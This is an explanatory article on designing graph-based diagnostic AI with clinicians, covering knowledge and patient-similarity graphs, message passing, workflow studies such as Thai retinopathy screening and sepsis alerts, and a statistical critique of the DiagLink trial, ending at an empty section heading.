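# Designing diagnostic AI with clinicians: graph-based tools, feedback and the evidence on joint decisions

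## Graph-based diagnostic tools and the clinician's part in them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a ranked list of possible diagnoses or a suggestion for the next test. Some of these tools use a graph, which is a network of points (nodes) connected by links (edges). The nodes may be diseases and symptoms, patients, cells on a microscope slide or the channels of a heart tracing. The clinician stays responsible for the diagnosis and may follow the tool's advice, ignore it or correct it. In some systems, those corrections change the advice given for later patients. Most trials of clinicians working with AI have used image-reading software or language models, so there is less evidence about clinicians using graph-based tools than about their use of diagnostic AI in general.

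A hypothetical 68-year-old man tells his general practitioner (GP) that he has been short of breath on the stairs for about a year and has a persistent dry cough. He takes amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can scar the lungs. One possible diagnosis is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Attention Mechanism-enhanced Deep Learning for the Differential Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a similar typical patient, who is more often male, usually over 60, and often has symptoms for about two years before the diagnosis. Doctors can diagnose the disease only after they exclude scarring from drugs, connective tissue disease and substances in the patient's surroundings. Heart failure and asthma are also possible diagnoses.

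*Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026) distinguishes two traditional ways software can help with such a list. The knowledge comes either from experts, who write if-then rules by hand, or from past records, in which a program finds patterns. Many tools now mix the two. *Digital support for chronic dyspnoea management in primary care* (Martin, Sunjaya and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of one such tool, BREATHE, in 40 Australian general practices. BREATHE computes probabilities for 22 causes of breathlessness, including pulmonary fibrosis and heart failure. It uses statistics from a British database with 384,994 recorded episodes of breathlessness for some causes and clinical knowledge alone for others, such as heart block. GPs can disregard all of its output.

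### What the nodes and edges stand for

BREATHE uses a Bayesian network, the older form of diagnostic graph. The nodes are variables such as smoking, bronchitis and an X-ray result, and the arrows between them carry probabilities.

A knowledge graph stores medical statements as edges, each with a head, a relation and a tail. The man's case involves (dry cough – symptom of – idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis), (breathlessness – symptom of – heart failure) and (amiodarone – can cause – lung scarring). An ontology, a formal list of the permitted types of node and relation, helps to keep one hospital's "dyspnoea" and another's "shortness of breath" on the same node. PrimeKG, a large graph that Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe, merges 20 sources into more than 129,000 nodes and 4 million edges. Some graphs also attach an evidence level to each relation, so that a well-established link can count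 for more than a tentative one. This general knowledge can be applied to the man only after a program matches the words in his record to nodes in the graph.

In a patient-similarity graph, nodes are people and edges join people with similar measurements. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* describes the main attraction, which is that a confirmed diagnosis can inform predictions for similar patients without one. This helps when confirmed cases are scarce. The graph can be very simple to build. *Explainable Dual‐Stream Graph Learning With Attention Fusion for Multi‐Stage Hepatitis C Classification* links each patient to the five nearest others. The idea of using similar patients is also old. In a 1988 discussion of a paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter on Bayesian networks, the statistician A. R. Thatcher proposed, as a shortcut, searching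 the records for past patients who matched the new one and taking the proportion who had the disease.

The result then depends on how similarity is measured. In *Edges are all you need*, each node is a single blood count, one patient can supply several nodes, and the distance between two nodes comes from age, sex and five blood values. By that measure, the breathless man's nearest neighbours could easily include men with heart failure, whose ages and blood counts resemble his but whose lungs do not. These graphs are known to have difficulty with patients who share surface features but have different diagnoses.

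If the GP refers him and a surgeon takes a piece of lung, a program can turn the pathologist's slide into a graph as well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2021) explain how in *A Survey on Graph-Based Deep Learning for Computational Histopathology*. The program first finds the cell nuclei and makes each one a node, with features such as size, shape and staining intensity. Edges join nuclei within a chosen distance of each other, or join each nucleus to its nearest few. A tissue graph uses whole regions of tissue as nodes. The 28 applications in the survey all concern cancer, so they apply to a scarred lung only by analogy. Closer to this patient's case, *Developing the Lung Graph-Based Machine Learning Model* divides the lungs on a CT scan into regions and treats each region as a node, to recognise scarring lung disease before anyone takes tissue.

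The last kind comes from the electrocardiogram (ECG), which the GP might record to check whether the heart explains the breathlessness. A standard ECG has 12 leads, each a view of the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. In *xGNN4MI* (Maurer, Hempel and colleagues, 2026), the graph represents the spatial relations between leads, and the model also uses changes in the signal over time.

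These graphs differ in what a clinician can check. A GP can judge whether an edge between amiodarone and lung scarring is correct. An edge between two nuclei 20 micrometres apart records only how close they are, so a doctor who doubts the prediction will find little to dispute in the edge itself.

### How a prediction travels along the edges

A graph neural network is a trained model that computes its output by passing information along edges, a procedure known as message passing. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describe it. In every round, the network combines the lists of a node's neighbours, mixes the result with the node's own list and writes a new list for that node. A common version of the rule is

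new h(v) = f( A · h(v) + B · average of h(u) over the neighbours u of v )

where h(v) is the list of numbers at node v, A and B are tables of weights, and f is a simple function that keeps the whole computation from collapsing into one weighted sum.

Suppose the man has five neighbours in a patient-similarity graph, and each person has a single number, a score from 0 to 1 for scarring on a scan. His score is 0.4. His neighbours have 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.6. If the network weighs his own score and the average equally and leaves out f, his new score is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5. In the same round, the network updates his neighbours' scores using their own neighbours, so after two rounds his score also reflects people two edges away. A real network uses a long list of numbers for each person, and training sets the weights by adjusting A and B until the final numbers fit the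 known diagnoses as well as possible.

After the last round, the model turns the numbers at the man's node in the patient graph into a probability. For his biopsy, it pools the numbers from all the nuclei and makes one prediction for the whole slide.

Wrong edges matter because a clinician cannot detect their effect from the final probability. If the neighbours with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are linked to the patient only by age and blood counts, their scores still raise his.

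### Adding a language model

The GP's note is free text, which a knowledge graph cannot process on its own. A large language model can read the note and write a diagnosis with reasons, but some of its statements may be false and its reasons are hard to trace to a source. This is the usual argument for pairing the two. In *DIAGLINK*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort the existing ways of pairing them into three groups. A program can look up relevant nodes and edges and add them to the language model's input. It can restrict the words the model may produce so that the output stays consistent with the graph. Or the language model can explore the graph itself, choosing which edge to follow next.

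DR.KNOWS, one of the systems in the survey by Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues, belongs to the first group. In rough outline, it would take the breathless man's complaints and the GP's assessment from the note and retrieve the part of the graph around them. It would then rank the paths there, such as one from dry cough to pulmonary fibrosis, and add the best ones to the text from which the language model writes its diagnosis. DiagLink, Zhou and colleagues' own system, takes possible diagnoses separately from the language model and the graph, then has the language model rank the combined list.

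### The loop between tool and clinician

None of this helps the man until somebody acts on it. The full sequence has six steps, and a tool can fail at any of them.

1. Data. The man's symptoms, drug list, examination and test results enter the system, with whatever is missing or out of date.
2. Prediction. The model computes a ranked list, say idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis first and heart failure second.
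3. Display. The interface shows the list to the GP, perhaps with an explanation path, which is the chain of edges that links his findings to a diagnosis.
4. Decision. The GP weighs the list against the man in the room and chooses a diagnosis or a test.
5. Correction. The GP, or a specialist later, records that something was wrong.
6. Changed tool. The developers or the software itself use the correction, and the next prediction differs.

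Step 5 covers two very different things. One is feedback that changes a single case. Suppose the amiodarone was missing because the drug list was out of date. When the GP adds it, the software recomputes and scarring from a drug moves above idiopathic fibrosis, but the correction doesn't affect the ranking for the next patient. BREATHE is designed to allow this kind of feedback. When a GP enters new results at a later visit, the algorithm recalculates the probabilities for that patient.

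If the drug list was complete but the graph had no edge from amiodarone to lung scarring, a specialist who adds the edge changes the tool, and every later patient on amiodarone may get a different list of diagnoses. Retraining on accumulated corrections also changes the tool, but nobody can then point to the one link that changed. Keeping a graph current is slow work, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management* (Zhang, Idnay and Weng, 2026) describes conventional knowledge resources as often static and very costly to update or extend. Corrections from daily use are therefore attractive, but they are riskier than they look, because a mistaken edge affects patients whom the person who added it will never meet. It seems reasonable to let any treating doctor correct a case and to ask for a second opinion before a correction alters the shared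 graph. Similarly, in DiagLink, physicians edit the reasoning for their own patient and experts review changes to the graph.

A tool can also change unintentionally. If the GP accepts the tool's wrong diagnosis and the record stores it as fact, later training may treat the mistake as evidence that the tool was right. Both accidental and deliberate changes of this kind are feedback loops, in which clinicians' responses to the tool change what it does next.

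### Designing for the people in the loop

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying findings from ergonomics and usability research. ISO confirmed the standard as current in 2025. The design team repeats four steps: study the users, their tasks and their surroundings; write down what the users need; produce a design; and evaluate it with users in mind. A prototype can be as simple as a sketch. BREATHE's developers held focus groups with GPs and specialists, and patients told them they tended not to think of breathlessness as something to raise with a doctor. That finding fits a tool that sends questions to the patient's phone before the appointment.

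The standard prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never use it. In the clinic, these are primarily patients. However, the standard states that it does not cover health or safety in detail. A team could follow it faithfully and build a tool that GPs find pleasant and quick but that makes their diagnoses worse. The team would therefore need to check separately whether the tool improves decisions.

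Improvement can mean augmentation or complementarity. Augmentation means that the clinician with AI does better than the clinician alone. Complementarity means that the clinician with AI does better than either the clinician or the AI alone. It is also called complementary team performance, as in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), or human–AI synergy, as in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally requires the pair's average error to be strictly lower than the smaller of the two separate errors.

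In an invented example, two clinics each see 100 breathless patients. Their clinicians are equally skilled and use the same AI, but the clinics present its advice differently.

| Patients | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinic A, together | Clinic B, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 whom both would get right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 whom only the clinician would get right | 10 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
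| 20 whom only the AI would get right | 0 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 whom both would get wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct diagnoses | 70 | 80 | 76 | 85 |

Clinic A has augmentation, since 76 beats 70, but not complementarity, since the AI alone would have reached 80. Clinic B has both. A clinician who always knew which opinion to trust would reach 90, and Clinic A falls short of that mostly because its clinician rejected correct advice for 12 patients. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and in this example it accounts for the whole difference between the clinics.

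Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, and a diagnosis of pulmonary fibrosis is plausibly such a case. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would aim for complementarity, because it could otherwise use whichever of the clinician and the AI did better alone. A trial that compares GPs with and without a tool can establish augmentation, but establishing complementarity also requires running the AI by itself on the same patients. Researchers often leave that out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, across many kinds of task, and only 171 came with a result for the AI alone.

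## Studying clinical work before designing the tool

An accurate model can still give its advice at a point in the working day when nobody can use it. Design teams try to prevent this by studying the work first. For a diagnostic tool, ISO's four steps become about six in practice: observe the work, interview clinicians, write requirements, build a prototype, test it with users, and revise. Most of the detailed accounts cover tools that read medical images or predict risk from hospital records. DiagLink, which uses a knowledge graph, is an exception.

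### Observing the work

A team that observes clinical work learns who enters the data, with what equipment, under what time pressure, and what happens to the patient afterwards. A well-known example is Google's screening tool for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's tool could in principle read an image in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

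For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied the tool in 11 Thai clinics, making regular visits over eight months to watch nurses work and interview them. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see no disease. Nurses also had to upload images to a remote server, and one said that a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients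 from taking part because of the cost and travel a referral could bring.

The threshold for rejecting images was defensible, since a blurred photograph can hide disease. Most of the harm came from the rule that sent every patient with a rejected image to a specialist. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a remedy in which eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records and then decided whether a referral was necessary.

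Accuracy figures would not have exposed the problem of images the software could not grade. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme, analysed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and reported 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease. It also reported 2,412 referrals, but that total combines patients with disease and those whose images the software could not grade.

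Spending a day in those clinics with a camera before setting the threshold would probably have revealed the bad light. *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* describes how a team in the United States tried to do this kind of work in advance, drawing up protocols, training documents and workflows with the people who would run the screening in primary care. The work was still in progress, so the paper can't show whether the planning prevented problems. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in The Lancet Digital Health, still listed slow internet and camera problems as lacking validated solutions.

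### Interviewing clinicians

Software logs can show that clinicians dismiss an alert, but designers usually have to ask the clinicians why. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed five physicians and a nurse about the sepsis alert in Epic, a widely used electronic health record. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within hours. The alert comes from a model that calculates a risk score from the patient's record. Each interview lasted about 35 minutes and began with a recent case, which kept the answers tied to real events.

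All six ignored the alert. One emergency physician said it ran three to four hours behind the doctors, so it often fired after treatment had begun, and hospital policy still required a nurse or doctor to respond. Emergency physicians already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour. The software listed how much each factor contributed to the score, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. Most could not say what they should do differently when a score was high.

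Doctors form hypotheses, order tests, revise the hypotheses and then decide. The researchers' main conclusion was that the alert addressed only the last stage, so it seemed to compete with doctors over the one judgement they regarded as their own. A more accurate alert might not have helped, as one physician said.

Interviews with six people recruited through colleagues and referrals cannot establish how clinicians in general see sepsis alerts. An alert can evidently be worth having. Zhou and colleagues cite TREWS, a sepsis warning system built into the record and the clinical workflow, which a study across several hospitals associated with an 18.7% relative reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The interviews are better evidence of what was wrong with one alert, which is more useful for a design team to know.

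Survey findings also depend on who answers. In *How Clinicians Perceive Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Technologies in Diagnostic Decision Making*, Hah and Goldin (2021) surveyed 114 nurse-practitioner students, whom they called clinicians, working through simulated cases. They concluded that AI guidance did not match the way the participants reasoned. The students' answers may be sound, but they provide little evidence of how a tool would fit into a busy clinic.

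### Writing requirements

A requirement states what the tool must do, in terms that someone can later check. It is most useful when the team also records the observation behind it, because they can then tell which requirements to drop when the facts change.

Zhang and colleagues based their design on the complaints. The alert came late, so their prototype, SepsisLab, forecasts risk over the next four hours. Doctors couldn't tell from a score what to do next, so SepsisLab also ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the forecast's uncertainty, and the doctor can select a test to see how its result might change the forecast. Both features serve the earlier stages of the diagnosis. Six clinicians tried the prototype, liked it and called it more of a collaborator, but nobody measured whether they diagnosed sepsis sooner.

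Without this step, a team tends to improve whatever it already has. Here that would have meant a better score, delivered just as late.

### Prototyping, testing and revising

A prototype can help people discover that they have been talking about different things. *Design of an interface to communicate artificial intelligence-based prognosis* (Staes, Beck and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for oncologists who are considering another round of treatment for advanced cancer. The model uses patient records to predict survival at six months. The first prototype, a PowerPoint drawing, exposed a basic misunderstanding within the team. Some members had believed that the model's output was the patient's expected survival, but it was a value for sorting patients into two risk groups. The drawing cost almost nothing and exposed a mistake that could have reached patients if it had been built into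 working software.

The prototypes led the team to change the model as well as the interface. Oncologists expected to see the type of cancer and where it had spread, so the team added both to the model, although they contributed very little to the prediction.

The team then tested successive versions with 13 oncologists from one cancer institute, who worked through patient cases and said aloud what they thought each part of the screen meant. One early graphic included the model's 30% cut-off between the two risk groups, which readers mistook for the patient's own chance of survival. The team removed the cut-off and instead showed the survival of patients with the same cancer, risk group and stage of treatment.

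The team distinguished explainability, an account of how the model reached its output, from interpretability, the clinician's ability to make sense of the output for this patient and act on it. Surprisingly, the oncologists preferred interpretability. They wanted to "tell a story" about how the patient's outlook had changed since earlier treatments, how similar patients had fared and what to do next. That preference fits their task of talking with patients about the future. It may not carry over to a GP choosing between pulmonary fibrosis and heart failure, who has to judge whether the reasoning holds. Staes and colleagues note that researchers working on urgent decisions have reported more demand for explanation.

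Questionnaire scores were a poor guide to what needed fixing. The average rating was 5.8 out of 7 in the fourth round and 5.6 in the fifth, but the comments still included new problems to fix.

*Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes Impetus, an image reader that points pathologists to suspicious regions of a tissue slide and learns from their labels. In work sessions with eight pathologists, the researchers found that a general explanation of how the AI picked out regions was not enough. Pathologists needed to see the evidence in the region in front of them, and they weighed each suggestion against the time it took to deal with. They would make a little extra effort to supply labels if the tool showed them how the model had improved. Some of these findings surprised the researchers, even though they had designed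 the tool for collaboration.

A team that collects feedback but doesn't revise the tool ends up with only a list of known faults. The oncology interface went through five rounds, the last four over 15 months, and still had faults that only its users could have pointed out. For example, the software counted only treatments given at the institute, so a patient who had already had several elsewhere appeared new to treatment and could get too hopeful a forecast. Changing the layout would not fix this, because the fault is in the data.

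### How often users shape these tools

Published examples are scarce. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, searched for research on cancer diagnosis published from 2019 to 2024. Of 258 articles, 36 concerned AI in oncology, and only five used feedback from users during the design. Two of those five describe the same breast-imaging tool.

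The true number is probably higher. The search terms included "human-centered AI" but not "user-centered design", the phrase many teams use for the same practice, and companies may study users without publishing. Still, all 36 papers matched a search for human–AI interaction, so one might have expected more than five.

General design guidance is no substitute for studying clinical work. In *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces*, Jung, Schuler and colleagues (2025) collected 240 recommendations from 47 articles, only 11 of them from healthcare, and condensed the recommendations to 64. They concluded that none was specific enough to implement directly in a clinical tool.

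### Where in the working day to put the tool

Developers often promise that their tools will save clinicians effort. The 2026 evidence supports this for software that drafts notes, but the evidence for diagnostic tools is thin and mixed. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 professionals. Thirteen tested note-taking software, and six tested imaging AI or decision support. None of the tools appears to have been graph-based.

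| Tool | Setting | Effect on the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Paediatric emergency care, 40 clinicians and nurses | Workload score rose from 43 to 57 |
| Prostate MRI reader | One radiology department, 91 cases | Reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes; no significant change in workload |
| PedsGuide, decision support | Simulation, 32 paediatric physicians | Mental demand fell by almost half |
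| Massive-transfusion support | Simulation, 44 clinicians | Workload score of 57.1, against 64.5 with paper |

Both favourable results come from simulations and both unfavourable ones from working hospitals, so the setting could explain the whole difference. These results therefore don't establish that alerts add work and that tools a clinician consults remove it. Bang rates the certainty of the evidence on imaging and decision support as very low. The review suggests that checking the AI's output is a burden, but none of the 21 studies measured that burden with a validated instrument.

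Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies from emergency departments in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*. Adoption was more consistently associated with integration into the electronic record, fit with the workflow and clinician involvement than with the algorithm's performance. This association comes from a small literature. Only 8 of the 20 studies with usable information had evaluated a tool live or prospectively, and usability testing was inconsistent. One study, across 12 departments, found that less experienced clinicians had more difficulty interpreting the output, which is a reason to include junior doctors among the testers.

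I don't think this evidence supports a rule, but a sensible default is for the tool to take over something the clinician already does. The questions BREATHE sends to the patient's phone could replace part of the history-taking. A ranked list that arrives after the GP has written the referral only gives the GP more to read.

The sepsis physicians wanted a prediction at the first encounter, when advice is most useful, but the vital signs and test results that a model needs often don't exist at that point. SepsisLab deals with this by showing the uncertainty in its predictions and suggesting tests. A graph-based tool could do something similar by pointing to the finding that would best separate the leading diagnoses.

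### A requirements list for a graph-based tool

DiagLink, which serves patients and physicians, started from four design requirements:

1. Patients and physicians share one process but see different screens. The physician can change or reject any proposed diagnosis, the system records each change, and patients see no diagnosis until a physician communicates it.
2. The language model, the graph and the experts work in a loop. The system labels which of them supplied each piece of information, and experts check new knowledge before it enters the graph.
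3. Evidence from the patient's account, the graph and the language model appears together, labelled by type.
4. The layout of the graph limits how much the physician has to take in at once.

Zhou and colleagues based these requirements on a literature review and regular discussions with two clinical experts, each with more than eight years of experience. The experts reported that patients struggle to describe their symptoms, which led to the guided conversation for patients. Clinicians said that a diagnosis alone was inadequate, which supports the third requirement. The second and fourth draw more on earlier research in human–computer interaction, so a team that borrows them should check them with its own physicians first.

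For the GP with the breathless patient, a first list might look like this.

| Requirement | Observation behind it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a list from an incomplete record and name the missing item that matters most | Thai nurses lost time when the software rejected poor images | Run the tool on 50 unselected records from the practice |
| Give the list while the GP is still choosing tests | Sepsis alerts came hours after the doctors' own diagnosis | Compare the time of the list with the time of the first test order |
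| Never demand a reply | Nurses had to answer sepsis alerts about patients already in treatment | Count compulsory clicks per consultation |
| Show the drug list and history the tool used, and let the GP correct them | The cancer tool missed treatment given elsewhere | Remove amiodarone from a test record and see whether GPs notice |
| Put the link between findings and diagnosis on the first screen | Only one of six clinicians knew that the sepsis score came with an explanation | Ask GPs, without prompting, why the first diagnosis is first |
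| Keep internal scores off the screen unless GPs read them correctly | Readers took a 30% cut-off for a patient's chance of survival | Ask GPs what each number and line thickness means |
| Answer within the consultation on the practice's own connection | Slow internet held one Thai clinic to ten patients in two hours | Time it on a busy morning |

The last two rows are especially relevant to graphs. DiagLink draws stronger relations as thicker lines, and a GP could easily take a thick line to mean a probable diagnosis. Large graphs may also be slow to search.

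None of the observations in the table come from general practice, and none of the tools involved were graph-based. The table is good enough for deciding what to look for on a first visit to a GP surgery. After that, each row needs an observation from the GPs who will use the tool, and any row that never gets one should be considered for deletion.

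## Showing clinicians how a graph led to a diagnosis

When diagnostic software ranks idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis first, an explanation path can help a GP decide whether to believe the diagnosis, since the GP can check each link between the patient's findings and the disease. But the links can all be true and still have little to do with why the software ranked the disease first. An important link can also be missing, which is much harder to notice. DiagLink is useful for studying both problems because Zhou and colleagues describe each step from the patient's first words to what the physician sees on screen.

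### How DiagLink arrives at three diagnoses

DiagLink uses PrimeKG as its graph and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, as its language model. It works as follows:

1. The language model interviews the patient in a text chat, fills in a history template and proposes three diagnoses of its own.
2. It picks the symptoms out of the history. For each one, the software finds the node whose name is closest in meaning, and drops the symptom if nothing is close enough.
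3. The software collects every disease that is one edge away from a matched symptom.
4. It scores those diseases by their distance from all the matched symptoms and keeps the best three.
5. It merges them with the language model's three, which leaves six diseases at most.
6. For each disease, it looks up a definition, the neighbouring symptoms and the shortest paths to the patient's symptoms. The language model reads this together with the history and rates each disease from 0 to 10.
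7. The physician sees the three diseases with the highest ratings.

The score in step 4 is

score(d) = sum of 1 / distance(d, s) over the patient's symptoms s

where the distance is the number of edges on the shortest path between disease d and symptom s. A symptom one edge away adds 1, a symptom two edges away adds ½, and a symptom with no route to the disease adds nothing.

The formula gives every edge the same weight, so a symptom that nearly every patient has counts the same as one that only a few have. It also favours diseases with many recorded symptoms, and common diseases are usually better documented than rare ones. The score is used only to choose which three diseases go forward from the graph.

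### A missing edge

Consider a second invented patient, a woman with breathlessness and a cough. Every night she takes nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, to prevent urinary infections. In rare cases the drug scars the lungs. Suppose the graph contains only these edges:

- Breathlessness and cough each join idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis.
- Breathlessness joins heart failure.
- A node called "fibrosis on scan" joins breathlessness, cough, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and nitrofurantoin lung disease.

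The drug nitrofurantoin has a node but no edges.

| Disease | Edges to breathlessness | Edges to cough | Sum of 1/distance | Candidate in step 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Nitrofurantoin lung disease | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | No |

The correct diagnosis never gets a score because both symptoms are two edges away from it and step 3 searches only one edge out. The 1.0 in the table is the score it would have received if step 3 had included it.

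Heart failure gets a third of a point for the cough because the graph links heart failure to breathlessness, breathlessness to pulmonary fibrosis, and pulmonary fibrosis to cough. This path is not evidence that heart failure explains the cough.

Adding an edge from the drug to the lung disease it causes would not change the score, because step 2 picks out symptoms and ignores drugs. Adding edges from both symptoms to nitrofurantoin lung disease would raise its score to 2.0, the same as idiopathic fibrosis. The language model would then have to use the antibiotic in the history to tell the two apart. It could also have proposed the drug-induced disease on its own in step 1, which is the main protection that DiagLink's design offers against gaps in the graph.

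Without that help, the GP sees two short paths from the symptoms to idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Every link in them is correct, and the error is in what the software left out. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2024) lists "why", "why not" and "what if" among the questions an explanation should answer. For this patient, a GP who could ask why no drug-induced disease is on the list would learn more than one who could only inspect the paths shown.

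The display can also show the status of each finding. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, describe software that separates findings nobody recorded from recorded findings that do not support the disease. It also marks findings that the graph represents only in part. They tested it on 30 patient records, checking each against dengue, malaria and influenza. When they labelled all these findings "missing", the recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 reports, and 10 prompts for urgent review disappeared. No clinicians used the software, and they present their checks as evidence of internal consistency rather than clinical validity.

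### What the physician sees

DiagLink's screen has three columns. The left column shows the patient's history, either as the original chat or as an organised summary, and the physician can reopen the conversation. The middle column shows the graph, with a bar below it for each of the three diagnoses. The bar's length shows the diagnosis's estimated relative likelihood, and the depth of its colour shows how serious it would be to miss that disease. The right column gives reasoning steps and suggested treatment, which the physician can edit. If the physician selects "cough" in one column, the screen highlights the same term in the others. Hovering over a medical fact shows who reviewed it and when.

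PrimeKG is far too large to draw, so DiagLink shows a small part of it and hides much of that part until the physician asks for it. The three diagnoses sit at the corners of a triangle, with the symptoms they all share in the middle. Symptoms from the patient's own history have their own colour. A longer path first appears only as a number of steps, and the physician can click to open it or to see definitions. When the physician selects one diagnosis, everything unrelated to it fades to grey and the rest regroups around it. The software also ranks the nodes by importance, and the physician chooses how many to display.

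Collapsing a path into a number saves space but hides the intermediate nodes. In the example, heart failure would show a three-step link to cough, and a GP who didn't open the link could not tell that it ran through a different disease. A designer could collapse only paths whose intermediate nodes a clinician has already checked.

Zhou and colleagues expected the graph to become crowded for diseases with many links. The physicians they interviewed were less worried, because the diseases with the most links tend to be the ones doctors know best. Their reasoning is plausible, but it comes from interviews, not from timing anyone on a crowded graph.

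### The DiagLink trial

Twelve physicians, with 5.3 years of practice on average, diagnosed 12 volunteers who played patients. The volunteers' scripts came from sample cases for a Royal Colleges of Physicians examination in Britain. Each physician used three systems, with a different case on each, and three different physicians diagnosed each case, one on each system. The first system was DiagLink. The second gave physicians the same graph and language model as separate tools, plus a text chat with the patient. The third was DiagLink with its predictions hidden until the physician asked to see them.

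| System | Correct first diagnosis | Correct diagnosis in the top three | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 18.6 minutes |
| DiagLink | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 7.8 minutes |
| DiagLink, predictions delayed | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9.8 minutes |

Two specialists compared DiagLink with the separate tools without knowing which system had produced each answer. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the reference or came close. Physicians' workload scores fell from 12.5 with the separate tools to 6.8 with DiagLink.

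The time saving is large, but it probably comes more from the automated interview than from the graph. The physician had to take the history by typing questions within a 20-minute limit when using the separate tools, whereas with DiagLink it was already prepared.

Physicians using DiagLink got two more cases right than the others did. Even if they got right every case that the others did, the usual test for paired results would give p = 0.5, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about half the time.

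The comparison with the delayed version tested for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion seen. If seeing the predictions early had narrowed physicians' thinking, the delayed version should have done better. It did better by one case, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 1.00). Zhou and colleagues concluded that DiagLink has no noticeable anchoring effect.

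The study cannot support that conclusion. It used McNemar's exact test, which counts only the cases where one system succeeded and the other failed, and tests whether the split is more lopsided than coin tosses would be likely to give. When the totals differ by a single case, the result is always p = 1.00, whether or not anchoring occurred. To reach p < 0.05, DiagLink would have had to fail on six cases that the delayed version got right, with none the other way round, which would have put its score at four against the delayed version's 10. An anchoring effect that led to one fewer correct diagnosis in every 12 patients would matter a great deal to a hospital, and this study had almost no chance of detecting it.

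The physicians also rated how far they trusted each of DiagLink's 36 suggestions. Trust averaged 81 out of 100 for the 17 correct suggestions and 30 for the 19 wrong ones. This difference may not reflect the physicians' own judgement, because the screen showed DiagLink's likelihood scores, which averaged 67 for the correct suggestions and 36 for the wrong ones. Physicians who simply trusted the suggestions with higher scores would have produced much the same pattern.

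### The missed nitrofurantoin case

Physicians using DiagLink left the correct diagnosis out of their top three in only one case, that of a woman with lung scarring from the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. She told the software that she had long taken a 50 mg antibiotic every night to prevent urinary infections, but she couldn't remember its name. DiagLink proposed idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scarring from connective tissue disease and scarring from smoking. After some thought, the physician gave the same three.

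Zhou and colleagues judged the outcome acceptably safe because DiagLink had placed the patient in the right broad group of lung diseases and recommended a detailed CT scan, lung function tests and a check on the antibiotic's name, which would have led to the answer. This is a reasonable defence of a first consultation but a weaker defence of the display, because the decisive clue was in the history and none of the three diagnoses used it. Nitrofurantoin is commonly used to prevent urinary infections, so a doctor thinking about the antibiotic might have guessed it. The physician's list matched the software's exactly, as would be expected if the physician had anchored on it, although the physician might have reached the same list alone.

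The invented graph above shows one way such a miss can happen. The actual cause may have been simpler, since both the graph and the language model had little information to use without the drug's name. In either case, the remedy is to show a note on the screen that the patient takes a regular medicine that the ranking has not used.

### Explaining a graph neural network

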